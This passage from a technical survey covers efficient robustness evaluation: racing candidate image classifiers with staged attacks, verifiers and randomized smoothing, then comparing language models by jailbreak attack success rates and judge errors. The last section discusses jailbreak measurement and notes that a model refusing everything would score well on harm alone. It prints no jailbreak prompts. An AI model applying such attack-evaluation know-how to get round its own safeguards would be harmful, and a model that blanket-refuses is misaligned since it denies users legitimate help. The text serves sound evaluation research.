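- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers.
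- **APGD-T** aims at one specific wrong class at a time, starting with the likeliest. Its loss compares the scores of the correct and target classes.
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- **Square** changes random square patches of the image and keeps changes that help. It needs no gradients, so masking doesn't stop it.

Melis and colleagues measured what each stage adds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 inputs. Three of their models were ordinary robust networks, and the fourth, a sparse ResNet-18, relied on masked gradients. The table gives the robust accuracy after each stage under ℓ∞ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, and in brackets the average number of passes per input up to that point:

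| Attacks so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Masked ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 71.4% (196) | 61.2% (186) | 59.7% (195) | 35.7% (142) |
| + APGD-T | 67.8% (1,440) | 58.6% (1,260) | 58.2% (1,262) | 24.4% (629) |
| + FAB-T | 67.8% (3,290) | 58.6% (2,859) | 58.1% (2,848) | 24.4% (1,267) |
| + Square | 67.8% (6,683) | 58.6% (5,792) | 58.1% (5,755) | 13.5% (1,818) |

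On the three ordinary networks, FAB-T and Square used 78% of the passes and together broke at most one more input in 1,000. Melis and colleagues conclude that these attacks are not worth the computation for such models. On the masked network, however, Square broke 109 of the 244 inputs that had survived every other attack, so leaving it out would give masked models an unfair advantage.

A tester can get most of the benefit of Square with little computation by running it on a few surviving inputs per candidate. If Square would break 45% of a candidate's surviving inputs, as on the masked network, there is only about a 0.3% chance that ten chosen at random would all withstand it. The tester should then run Square on all the surviving inputs of any candidate that loses one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also kept Square and left out FAB, which fits these results. To reduce computation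 further, it attacked only a random quarter of the test inputs, which doubles the standard error of each score.

In a race based on the same table, the WideResNet leads with 71.4% after APGD-CE, so it gets the full attack first. Its score falls to 67.8%, which is still above the other three models' first-stage scores, so the race ends. The race takes 7,206 passes per input, 64% fewer than the 20,048 needed to run the full attack on all four models.

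### Nested budgets for whole curves

Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per input, each containing the one before. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly added either a new attack or more passes for one already in the set, choosing whichever improved the results most per extra pass. They used 17 models to build the sets and 13 others to test them. The sets came about as close to the best known results on the 13 test models as on the original 17, with a difference below 0.4 percentage points.

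These are minimum-norm attacks, so one run gives the whole robustness-perturbation curve, and Scionis and colleagues apply the safe rule to all of it. They compared a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, tested with 4,000 passes, to a stronger ℓ∞-trained model tested with 12,000. The first model's curve was already lower at every perturbation size, so they could reject it after a third of the full number of passes. At 8/255, it scored 36.0% and the stronger model scored 66.7%.

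Their published scores for 20 CIFAR-10 models allow a larger test. Under ℓ∞ at 8/255, the leader scores 67.9% with both 4,000 and 12,000 passes per input, and the next best model scores 67.8% with 4,000. A tester could therefore stop after evaluating the leader in full and the other 19 models with 4,000 passes each, using 88,000 passes per input instead of 240,000, or 63% fewer. The leader is the most robust on these 1,000 inputs, but a lead of one input is almost no evidence that it is more robust than the next best model in general.

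A race with these budgets can save at most two thirds of the passes, because every model has to go through the first 4,000. AutoAttack has an advantage here, since it needed fewer than 200 passes per input on models that withstood none of its attacks. Fixed budgets are more useful when the tester wants the whole curve.

How much a weak attack overstates robustness depends on the norm. When the attack budget rose from 4,000 to 12,000 passes, no model lost more than 0.6 points under ℓ∞ at the standard perturbation size, but one lost 3.2 points under ℓ1. All the attacks in these sets use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that such attacks don't faithfully test models that mask their gradients. Those models also need a black-box attack.

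### Weak attacks during training

Some researchers have used weak attacks as an approximation without the safe rule. Mendes, Romano and Garlan studied how to tune adversarial training in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023). They varied the number of attack steps during training and asked whether settings that did well with fewer steps also did well with 20. Their data cover 19,208 configurations and took about 50,000 GPU hours to collect.

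The correlation with the 20-step results was always above 80% and usually above 90% with five or ten steps, but fell as low as 53% with a single step, mainly at larger perturbation sizes. Mendes and colleagues then let a tuning program choose the number of attack steps as well as the number of passes through the training data. It reached equally good settings up to 2.1 times faster than the same program without that choice, and up to 3.7 times faster than Hyperband. Reducing only the number of attack steps worked less well than shortening the training.

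Training with a weaker attack produces a different network, so its result does not bound the result of training with a stronger one. The risk of wrongly eliminating an option is acceptable in a search for good training settings, because each mistake loses only one of thousands. A team choosing among a few finished models has less reason to accept that risk, since it can use the safe rule.

### Faster strong attacks

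Liu and colleagues designed Adaptive Auto Attack (A³) to avoid wasting computation on images it probably can't break. At the start of each restart, A³ sorts the surviving images by margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score) and stops attacking those with the lowest values, which are furthest from misclassification. It drops none at first, then 10% more at each restart until it has dropped 90%, and then slowly increases the share to 97%. The remaining images get longer attacks. A³ counts the model as robust on the abandoned images, so the score remains an upper bound on robust accuracy.

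A³ also starts its search in directions that led to successes in the first restart. On 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, it always gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by about 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. The reduction was much smaller on models with signs of masking, such as Interpolation, where A³ used 2.6 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

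Pan and colleagues' constraint-relaxation attack is even faster. Ordinary attacks can get stuck because they keep the perturbation within $\varepsilon$ at every step. This attack works in intervals of 30 steps. For the first ten steps of each interval, it lets the perturbation exceed $\varepsilon$ by the current step size, then brings it back within $\varepsilon$. The step size halves with each interval, and so does the allowed excess. At every step, the attack also tests a copy of the perturbation clipped to $\varepsilon$, and only these copies can count as successes.

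On 95 of 105 RobustBench models, it found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, with 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. For the model on which AutoAttack takes 115 hours, savings of this size would cut the time to about three hours. Two networks were compared in detail. On the first, it missed none of AutoAttack's successes and found 18 new ones, ten of which AutoAttack failed to find in all 100 repetitions with different random seeds. On the second, it missed five of AutoAttack's successes and found 15 new ones.

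A stronger attack can change the order of models with similar robustness. AutoAttack gave two CIFAR-10 models robust accuracies of 68.06% and 67.73%, while constraint relaxation gave them 67.35% and 67.55%. The regret from choosing the wrong one is only 0.2 points, but the reversal shows that a narrow lead under one attack is weak evidence that a model is more robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that its attack, BETA, was 5.1 times faster than AutoAttack on top RobustBench models, and that AutoAttack's estimates were no better despite the extra time.

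Every candidate should face the same implementation of whichever attack the tester chooses. In *AttackBench* (2025), Cinà, Rony and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any of them found. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in a popular library scored about 26% because the library's default of five random starts used up the budget. No attack reached 100%, which is a good reason to use several in the final stage.

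### Racing attacks against one model

Even AutoAttack can act as a weak attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that searches for the best attack on a given model. The tool is also called A³, but is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' method. It can change the attack, its settings and its loss function. It can also remove layers that hide gradients, or replace their gradients with approximations. It then checks any adversarial example on the original model.

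The search uses successive halving with attacks as the candidates. It tries 64 attacks on 100 inputs, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of inputs and repeats until one attack remains. It then searches for a second attack on the inputs that the first failed to break, and then for a third. The scores remain valid even though the attacks are chosen on the test inputs, because every success is a real adversarial example.

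Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. On ten of these, their attacks broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more inputs than AutoAttack. The largest gap was for a defence that detects and rejects suspicious inputs, which scored 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under a sequence of three discovered attacks and 26.87% under eight. A race that treated AutoAttack as the full attack would have ranked this model above the study's five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the best of which scored 62.80%.

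For those five networks, the search took 9 to 13 hours per model and lowered the score by at most 0.08 points. It therefore makes sense only when a leading candidate has an unusual component, such as a detector, random choices or a layer without gradients. If the leader's score stays above the others' existing scores after the search, the selection can stop. If it falls below one of them, the new leader needs its own search, because results from standard attacks alone aren't enough to select it over a model tested with a tailored attack.

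### Which savings multiply

A faster attack reduces the computation in every cell of the grid, and a race reduces the number of cells, so the savings multiply. If a race halves the number of evaluations and constraint relaxation takes a fortieth of the passes, about an eightieth of the original computation remains. This assumes the race drops weak and strong models' cells in equal proportion. In practice it drops mostly weak models' cells, which take fewer passes under AutoAttack, so the combined saving is somewhat smaller.

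The savings from staged attacks and from dropping models early overlap much more, because both mainly reduce computation on the losing models. In the race among Melis and colleagues' four models, the winner already accounts for 93% of the remaining passes, so dropping the other three without testing them would save only another 7%. To save much more, the tester has to use less computation on the leading model, through a faster strong attack, fewer inputs or A³'s method of abandoning hard images.

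Starting with weak attacks also saves less compute when a strong attack is fast. On a WideResNet-28-10, constraint relaxation took 190 passes per input, about as many as APGD-CE alone. For ordinary adversarially trained models, a sensible plan is to race all the candidates with constraint relaxation, then run AutoAttack, including Square, on the last two or three. If the winner's score falls below the last score of a dropped model, that model should be tested with the same attack on the same inputs.

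## Allocating verifier time and smoothing samples

A team that needs a guarantee can run a verifier or use randomized smoothing, which certifies a model by testing it on many noisy copies of each input. Both can take far more computation than a race needs. Each verifier query checks one candidate on one input, and verifiers often spend most of their time on queries they never resolve. Smoothing usually draws enough copies to measure how large a perturbation the model can withstand on an input, but a race needs only a yes or no at one perturbation size.

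### Bounding and splitting

A verifier works with the margin $m$, the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If $m$ stays positive for every allowed perturbation, the model is robust on that input. Computing the lowest possible $m$ is hard because of the network's ReLU units, each of which outputs $\max(0,z)$ for its input $z$. If $z$ keeps the same sign under every allowed perturbation, the unit is stable and behaves like a linear function. If $z$ can range from some $l<0$ to some $u>0$, the unit is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

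$$a z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The verifier can quickly compute a lower bound on $m$ from such lines, but the true minimum may be higher. Take a toy network with a single input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the margin

$$m = 0.1 + \max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-0.5).$$

The true minimum of $m$ is 0.1, so the network is robust. But both units are unstable, and the best lower bound from the lines is −0.4, which is too loose to prove robustness. The verifier then splits the problem at $x = 0$. If $x \le 0$, both units output 0 and $m = 0.1$. If $x \ge 0$, the first unit outputs $x$ and the upper line for the second tightens to $0.5x$, so $m \ge 0.1 + x - x = 0.1$. Since $m$ is positive in both cases, the proof is complete.

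This method is called branch and bound. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) explains why it is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time. Once the verifier has split every unstable unit, only linear problems remain, and it can solve those exactly. But 30 unstable units can produce over a billion cases. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022), splitting works well on small networks with few unstable units, but each split achieves less on larger networks or ones trained without verification in mind. The verifier in that paper bounds groups of units together, which gives tighter bounds and so needs fewer splits.

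Running times vary so widely because a query can end at any of these stages. An attack may find a counterexample at once, the first bound may be enough, or the verifier may still be splitting when time runs out. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 600 seconds per query. On a small convolutional MNIST network, it settled 979 of 980 queries in 1.26 GPU hours, an average of under five seconds per query. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark called Marabou, it settled only 193 of 500 queries in 51.73 hours. If the other 307 all ran for the full 600 seconds, they used 51.2 hours, and the settled queries averaged about 11 seconds.

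### What the verification competitions show

The best public record of what verifiers can settle comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for it:

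| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Whole regular track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The tool settled 94% of the regular track, but its share on a team's own models may differ, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose many of the queries for their difficulty. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, they removed queries that simple bounds could prove. For the certified-training benchmark, they included 18 queries on which α,β-CROWN had run out of time after 1,000 seconds. Changes in the benchmarks also make it hard to compare years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen,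 Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 queries the previous year, proving 1,493 and refuting 1,082, but on a different set of problems.

A tester can try a second verifier on a survivor's unsolved inputs, provided that verifier is sound. It may settle some of them, since König found that no verifier was best everywhere and that each solved some queries the others couldn't. In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. But ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark is a weak test of soundness because its designers had removed most inputs with known counterexamples.

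### Dropping models while some queries are unsolved

Suppose a test set has $n$ inputs. For candidate $i$, let $V_i$ be the number of inputs with a proof and $C_i$ the number with a counterexample, including inputs that the candidate misclassifies without any perturbation. All other inputs are unsolved, including those that the tester hasn't reached yet. The candidate's robust accuracy on the test set must then satisfy

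$$\frac{V_i}{n} \;\le\; \rho_i \;\le\; \frac{n - C_i}{n}.$$

As in the earlier comparison of attack and certified scores, the tester can drop a candidate when its upper end is below another candidate's lower end. Take three candidates and 100 inputs:

| Candidate | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Q | 50 | 42 | 8 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
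| R | 55 | 30 | 15 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

Q can reach at most 0.58, below the 0.60 already proved for P, so the tester drops Q. R could still reach 0.70, so it has to stay, although it has fewer proofs and more counterexamples than P.

Equivalently, P eliminates R when $V_P + C_R > n$. The sum is now 60 + 30 = 90, so the tester needs 11 more results, each a proof for P or a counterexample for R. Proofs for R and counterexamples for P don't help eliminate R, and are useful only if R turns out to be the better model.

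This rule is never wrong about the test set if the verifier is sound, but it is slow. If P's proofs and Q's counterexamples arrive at a steady rate, their sum passes 100 only after 99 inputs. To stop sooner, the tester can combine the rule with a Hoeffding race. Using only the inputs tested so far, the tester sets a candidate's lower limit at the proved share minus the half-width, and its upper limit at the share not refuted plus the half-width. The half-width is the same as before, and so is the error guarantee, because unsolved queries can only move the limits further apart.

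### Attacking first and raising the time limit in stages

Eliminating a weak model requires counterexamples, and attacks find most of them with little computation. Ladner and colleagues' competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs projected gradient descent and then tries to prove robustness from bounds alone, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It therefore makes sense to attack every candidate first and then run the verifier on the one with the best attack score. Each proof raises the score that the others must reach, so some may be eliminated without any verifier calls.

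Many verifiers already begin with an attack, including the three that Kaulen and colleagues studied. Running the attack separately still helps because the tester can see every candidate's attack score before committing hours to proofs.

The time limit can also start low. Suppose a 10-second limit leaves P with 52 proofs, and Q with 46 proofs, 42 counterexamples and 12 unsolved inputs. Q could still reach 0.58, so it stays. The tester then gives P's unsolved inputs a longer limit. Once P has 59 proofs, the tester can eliminate Q without rerunning its 12 unsolved inputs. At a limit of 1,000 seconds each, those runs could have taken more than three hours.

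The Marabou results show roughly how much time a short limit can save. Under the same assumption as before, the 193 settled queries took about 2,030 seconds in total, so at most 33 of them took longer than a minute. A one-minute limit would therefore have settled at least 160 of them and cut the time for the whole benchmark from 51.7 hours to at most 5.7. The saving is smaller where proofs take longer. On a fully connected MNIST network with eight layers, the settled queries averaged 53 seconds, so a one-minute limit might leave many of them open.

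If the verifier can't resume a stopped run, it has to start again at each longer limit. With limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, a query that goes through all three takes at most 1,110 seconds, 11% more than a single 1,000-second run. The added time matters little if most queries finish early or belong to candidates that drop out.

### Predicting timeouts

Kaulen and colleagues predict which queries will time out and stop those early, instead of using one short limit for every query. Every ten seconds, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) estimates the probability that the verifier will fail to finish within 600 seconds. If the estimate exceeds 99%, the run ends and the query counts as unsolved.

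Some of the forest's features are available near the start, such as the score difference Δ that König used to order inputs, the first bounds, the result of the initial attack and the number of unstable units. The rest describe progress: the current bounds, the number of cases and the share the verifier has proved. The forest has to predict only whether a query will finish. König found that predicting the exact running time was still difficult.

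On average, the method cut running time by 64% and settled almost as many queries. It caught 84% of the timeouts among queries that ran past the first ten seconds, and wrongly stopped 5% of those that would have finished. Results for α,β-CROWN show how much the saving varies:

| Benchmark | Hours, full limit | Hours, with prediction | Settled queries lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 51.73 | 2.47 | 1 of 193 |
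| CIFAR-100 | 24.73 | 4.91 | 1 of 361 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 14.63 | 4.54 | 0 of 421 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 1.26 | 1.00 | 10 of 979 |

These figures leave out the computation for training the forest. Kaulen and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the queries, each run until it finished or reached the limit, and tested it on the remaining fifth. A team that did the same with 500 new queries like Marabou's would run 400 in full and save 95% of the time on the other 100, for a total saving of only about 19%. The method would save more time if a forest trained on one candidate also worked on the others. The experiments don't show whether it does, because each forest was specific to one benchmark and one verifier.

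Under the interval rule, a wrong prediction leaves one more input unsolved. This widens the candidate's range and may delay a decision, but it can't cause a false elimination. A wrong prediction is more harmful in a race that counts only proofs, such as König's, where one missed proof can eliminate the best model.

### When the time limit favours the wrong model

Counting only proofs rewards models that are easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks from certified training, with α,β-CROWN running for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test inputs per network. Adding the unsolved share to the proved share gives each network's range:

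| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Network | Proved | Unsolved | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
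| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so they don't show which network in each pair is more robust, despite the amount of computation. The 2,994 unsolved queries alone took about 830 hours if they all ran to the time limit.

In the first pair, the standard network leads by 5.76 points on proofs, but the wide network has more than twice as many unsolved inputs. If the same share of unsolved inputs is robust for both networks, the wide one is more robust overall whenever that share exceeds 74%. This is quite possible, because the verifier found no counterexample for any of the unsolved inputs. Unless the team needs a guarantee, it should keep both networks and compare them under a strong attack.

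The choice of verifier can have a similar effect. On a five-layer fully connected MNIST network, Kaulen and colleagues' three verifiers settled 868, 580 and 430 of 960 queries. On the small convolutional network, they settled 979, 931 and 958 of 980. A race that counts proofs and uses the third verifier could penalise the fully connected network heavily for queries that α,β-CROWN can settle.

If the finish time of each proof is recorded, a single run with a limit of 1,000 seconds also gives the score at every shorter limit. If two candidates change places between 100 and 1,000 seconds, or if one is still gaining proofs quickly at the end, the winner may depend on the limit.

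### Certifying with noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids the splitting problem because it only needs to run the network, whatever its size or structure. Ferrari and colleagues distinguish verifiers, which analyse a network as it is, from stochastic methods like smoothing, which build a robust model from an existing classifier. The smoothed model adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A race on smoothing certificates therefore compares the smoothed models, and the team has to deploy the winner in its smoothed form.

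Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and $p$ the probability that the original classifier labels a noisy copy correctly. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed model is correct under every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The tester can't compute $p$ exactly, so smoothing estimates a lower limit for it from the copies. The certificate can therefore be wrong, with a small probability that the tester chooses.

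Researchers usually draw 100,000 copies per input to measure the radius accurately, compared with the roughly 6,900 passes per input estimated earlier for AutoAttack on candidate A. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and an error probability of 0.001, the certified radius is about 0.95 if all 100,000 answers are correct, so one run covers a wide range of perturbation sizes.

A race at a fixed radius needs far fewer copies. For $r = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, it only has to establish that $p$ is at least $\Phi(1) = 0.8413$. If $p$ were lower, the chance that $n$ copies would all get the correct label would be less than $0.8413^n$, which falls below 0.001 at $n = 40$, so 40 unanimous copies are enough, compared with the customary 100,000. The number needed grows quickly with the radius. At the same noise level, a radius of 0.50 takes 301 unanimous copies and a radius of 0.75 takes 5,114.

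### Giving each input the samples it needs

Requiring all 40 copies to be correct is too strict for many inputs. Even if $p = 0.99$, at least one of the 40 copies will be wrong about a third of the time. With 54 copies, the tester can allow one mistake without raising the error probability, and the input then passes about 90% of the time. Inputs with $p$ closer to 0.8413 need many more copies, and the tester doesn't know beforehand which inputs those are.

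A sequential test solves this by continuing until the evidence is strong enough. It can use the same kind of bet as the betting race. The tester starts with a capital of 1, picks a value $q$ above 0.8413, and multiplies the capital by

$$\frac{q}{0.8413} \text{ after a correct copy,} \qquad \frac{1-q}{0.1587} \text{ after a wrong one.}$$

The tester can certify the input as soon as the capital reaches 1,000, which happens with probability at most 0.001 if $p$ is no higher than 0.8413. Since $p$ is unknown, the tester can again average several bets, here with $q$ set to 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. The next table compares approximate sample sizes at $r = \sigma = 0.25$:

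| $p$ | Largest radius smoothing could certify | Copies, fixed in advance | Copies on average, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 155 | 145 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 640 | 570 |
| 0.86 | 0.27 | 7,000 | 6,200 |

The fixed sample sizes give a 90% chance of a certificate, but choosing them requires knowing $p$ in advance. The sequential test needs a similar number of samples without knowing $p$. Even in the last row, it uses about a sixteenth of the customary 100,000 samples.

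The tester also has to stop on inputs that will never pass. A second bet, with $q$ below 0.8413, gains when copies are wrong and can show that $p$ is too low. If only half the copies are correct, a bet with $q = 0.5$ takes about 22 copies on average to reach 1,000. Testing could continue almost indefinitely when $p$ is very close to 0.8413, so the tester needs a cap, perhaps 10,000 copies, after which the input counts as unsolved.

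The interval rule then works as it does for verifiers, except that the interval bounds the share of inputs that smoothing can certify. A low $p$ shows that smoothing can't certify the input at this radius, but it doesn't show that an adversarial example exists, so an upper bound on the smoothed model's robust accuracy still requires an attack.

### How errors add up across a race

Eight candidates and 1,000 inputs can produce 8,000 certificates. With an error probability of 0.001 per input, up to eight of them could be false on average, and the chance of at least one false certificate could be close to 1.

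A tester who wants every certificate to be correct can divide the permitted error among them. Suppose the tester allows the whole race a 5% chance of error, with half reserved for sampling noise and half for the elimination rule. Each certificate then gets an error probability of 0.025/8,000, or about three in a million. At $r = \sigma = 0.25$, this raises the number of unanimous copies needed from 40 to 74. The increase is modest because this number depends only on the logarithm of the error probability.

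A race on average scores can tolerate a few false certificates. If the error probability is 0.001 per input, false certificates raise a candidate's expected score by at most 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The tester can subtract this amount from each candidate's lower limit in the Hoeffding race and keep the smaller samples. In the running example, where the closest candidates, A and B, are 2 points apart, the correction would hardly affect when candidates drop out.

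## Comparing language models under adversarial prompts

When the candidates are language models, the adversary changes the wording of a request instead of the pixels of an image. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer. Each input in the race is a harmful request, and the candidate with the lowest attack success rate wins.

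Nobody appears to have published a race or bandit method that selects among language models on robustness, so the design at the end of this section adapts methods developed for other problems. Adapting them takes some care because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a second model, called a judge, usually decides which answers are harmful and is sometimes wrong. Attacks also differ greatly in how much computation they use, and many work best on the model they were developed for.

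### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on which requests the tester uses, what counts as success and what the attacker may do, including the number of attempts. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and the measurements are valid.

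The number of attempts alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% for one attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for another. The 89% came from picking the most harmful of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% from a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful one 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers vary a lot. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful.

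The number of attempts allowed per request can also change which candidate wins. Suppose that model K has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at any request, while model L always gives harmful answers to the same 10% of requests and never to the others. With one attempt, the adversary succeeds on 2% of requests against K and 10% against L. With 50 attempts, the rate rises to 64% against K and stays at 10% against L. The tester should set the number of attempts before the race, based on how many the adversary could make.

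Some settings can't separate the candidates. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 harmful requests in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. The attack success rate was 0% for all four when they always chose the most likely next word, but the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.004 for two of them and 0.211 for a third, Mistral-7B. Kapoor and colleagues then applied 18 jailbreak templates and sampled 100 answers for each template and request, and the rate reached 100% for these three models. No elimination rule can rank candidates that all score 0% or all score 100%, so a small pilot should check that the scores fall in between.

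Models can't be compared fairly using an attack that was adapted to one of them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, therefore exclude any model that helped to create or tune the attacks. They found afterwards that one of their eight tested models, Qwen2.5-7B, had helped to generate the prompts for one attack, but they kept it in the results with a warning that it may look weaker than it is. To keep a race fair, the tester can either give every candidate the same prompts, developed on models outside the race, or adapt the same attack to each candidate with the same budget. Adapting the attack is closer to what a determined adversary would do, but takes more computation.

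The race should also rank models by their rate of unsafe answers under attack, not by the increase the attack causes. Across the eight models, Maple and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them, but three of the larger models had lower rates with attacks than without. These models may be robust, or they may have misunderstood the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. A model that is already unsafe without an attack can also show a small increase. A model that refuses everything would win on either score, so the tester should first require a minimum level of usefulness.

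### More requests or more answers per request

Because answers vary, the tester has to decide whether to use more requests or collect more answers to each one. Let $\theta_j$ be the probability that a candidate gives a harmful answer to request $j$ under attack. Let $V_b$ be the variance of $\theta_j$ between requests and $V_w$ the average of $\theta_j(1-\theta_j)$, the variance within a request. With $n$ random requests and $r$ answers to each, the measured success rate has variance

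$$\frac{V_b}{n} + \frac{V_w}{nr} = \frac{r\,V_b + V_w}{N}, \qquad N = nr.$$

For a fixed number of answers $N$, the variance is lowest at $r = 1$. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a related estimate, provided that new prompts are available at no extra cost. Suppose that a candidate's average success rate is 20%, with $V_b = 0.06$ and $V_w = 0.10$, and that the tester can afford 1,000 answers:

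| Requests | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 points |

With one answer per request, the results are independent 0/1 values, and the earlier elimination rules apply unchanged.

Repeats become worthwhile when each request needs its own attack. If developing an attack takes as much computation as $c$ answers, the best number of answers per request is about

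$$r = \sqrt{\frac{c\,V_w}{V_b}}.$$

For $c = 50$ this is about 9. A budget equal to 5,100 answers then allows these choices:

| Answers to each request | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 9 | 86 | 2.9 points |
| 50 | 51 | 3.5 points |

Repeating requests also helps when the tester has no new ones left. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) notes that if the target is the average over a fixed benchmark, the variance between items no longer adds to the error once the sample includes all of them. Sending 200 requests five times each gives a standard error of 1.0 point for those 200 requests, but still 2.0 points for the population they came from.

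Evaluators often strike a poor balance between repeating calls, adding items and varying the prompt wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to divide a fixed number of calls among these. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first adding items and then varying the prompt wording.

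Different attacks on the same request are also a kind of repeat. Maple and colleagues' results cover 11 attacks on 264 requests, which gives 2,904 attacked prompts per model but not 2,904 independent results. A race should average each candidate's results on a request across attacks and count that average as one result. The average lies between 0 and 1, so the Hoeffding rule still works.

Some users care less about the average than about how many requests a model refuses reliably. Showing that a model refuses one request at least 95% of the time, with 95% confidence, takes 59 refusals in a row. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of answers needed by repeating mainly the prompts whose status is still unclear. This method needed 43–44% fewer answers on two benchmarks for AI agents. It saved few on 100 harmful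 requests from JailbreakBench, because the model tested behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

### Judge errors that reverse a ranking

A judge makes two kinds of error: it misses harmful answers and flags harmless ones. If a model's true success rate is $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones. If both rates are the same for every candidate, and TPR is higher than FPR, the ranking stays correct and only the gaps shrink. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, each gap shrinks to 60% of its true size, and the race needs nearly three times as many requests.

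Errors that differ between models are more serious. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of each model's answers, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Such errors can also put the wrong model first, as in this invented case:

| Model | True rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 30% | 0.95 | 0.15 | 39% |
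| T | 36% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 32% |

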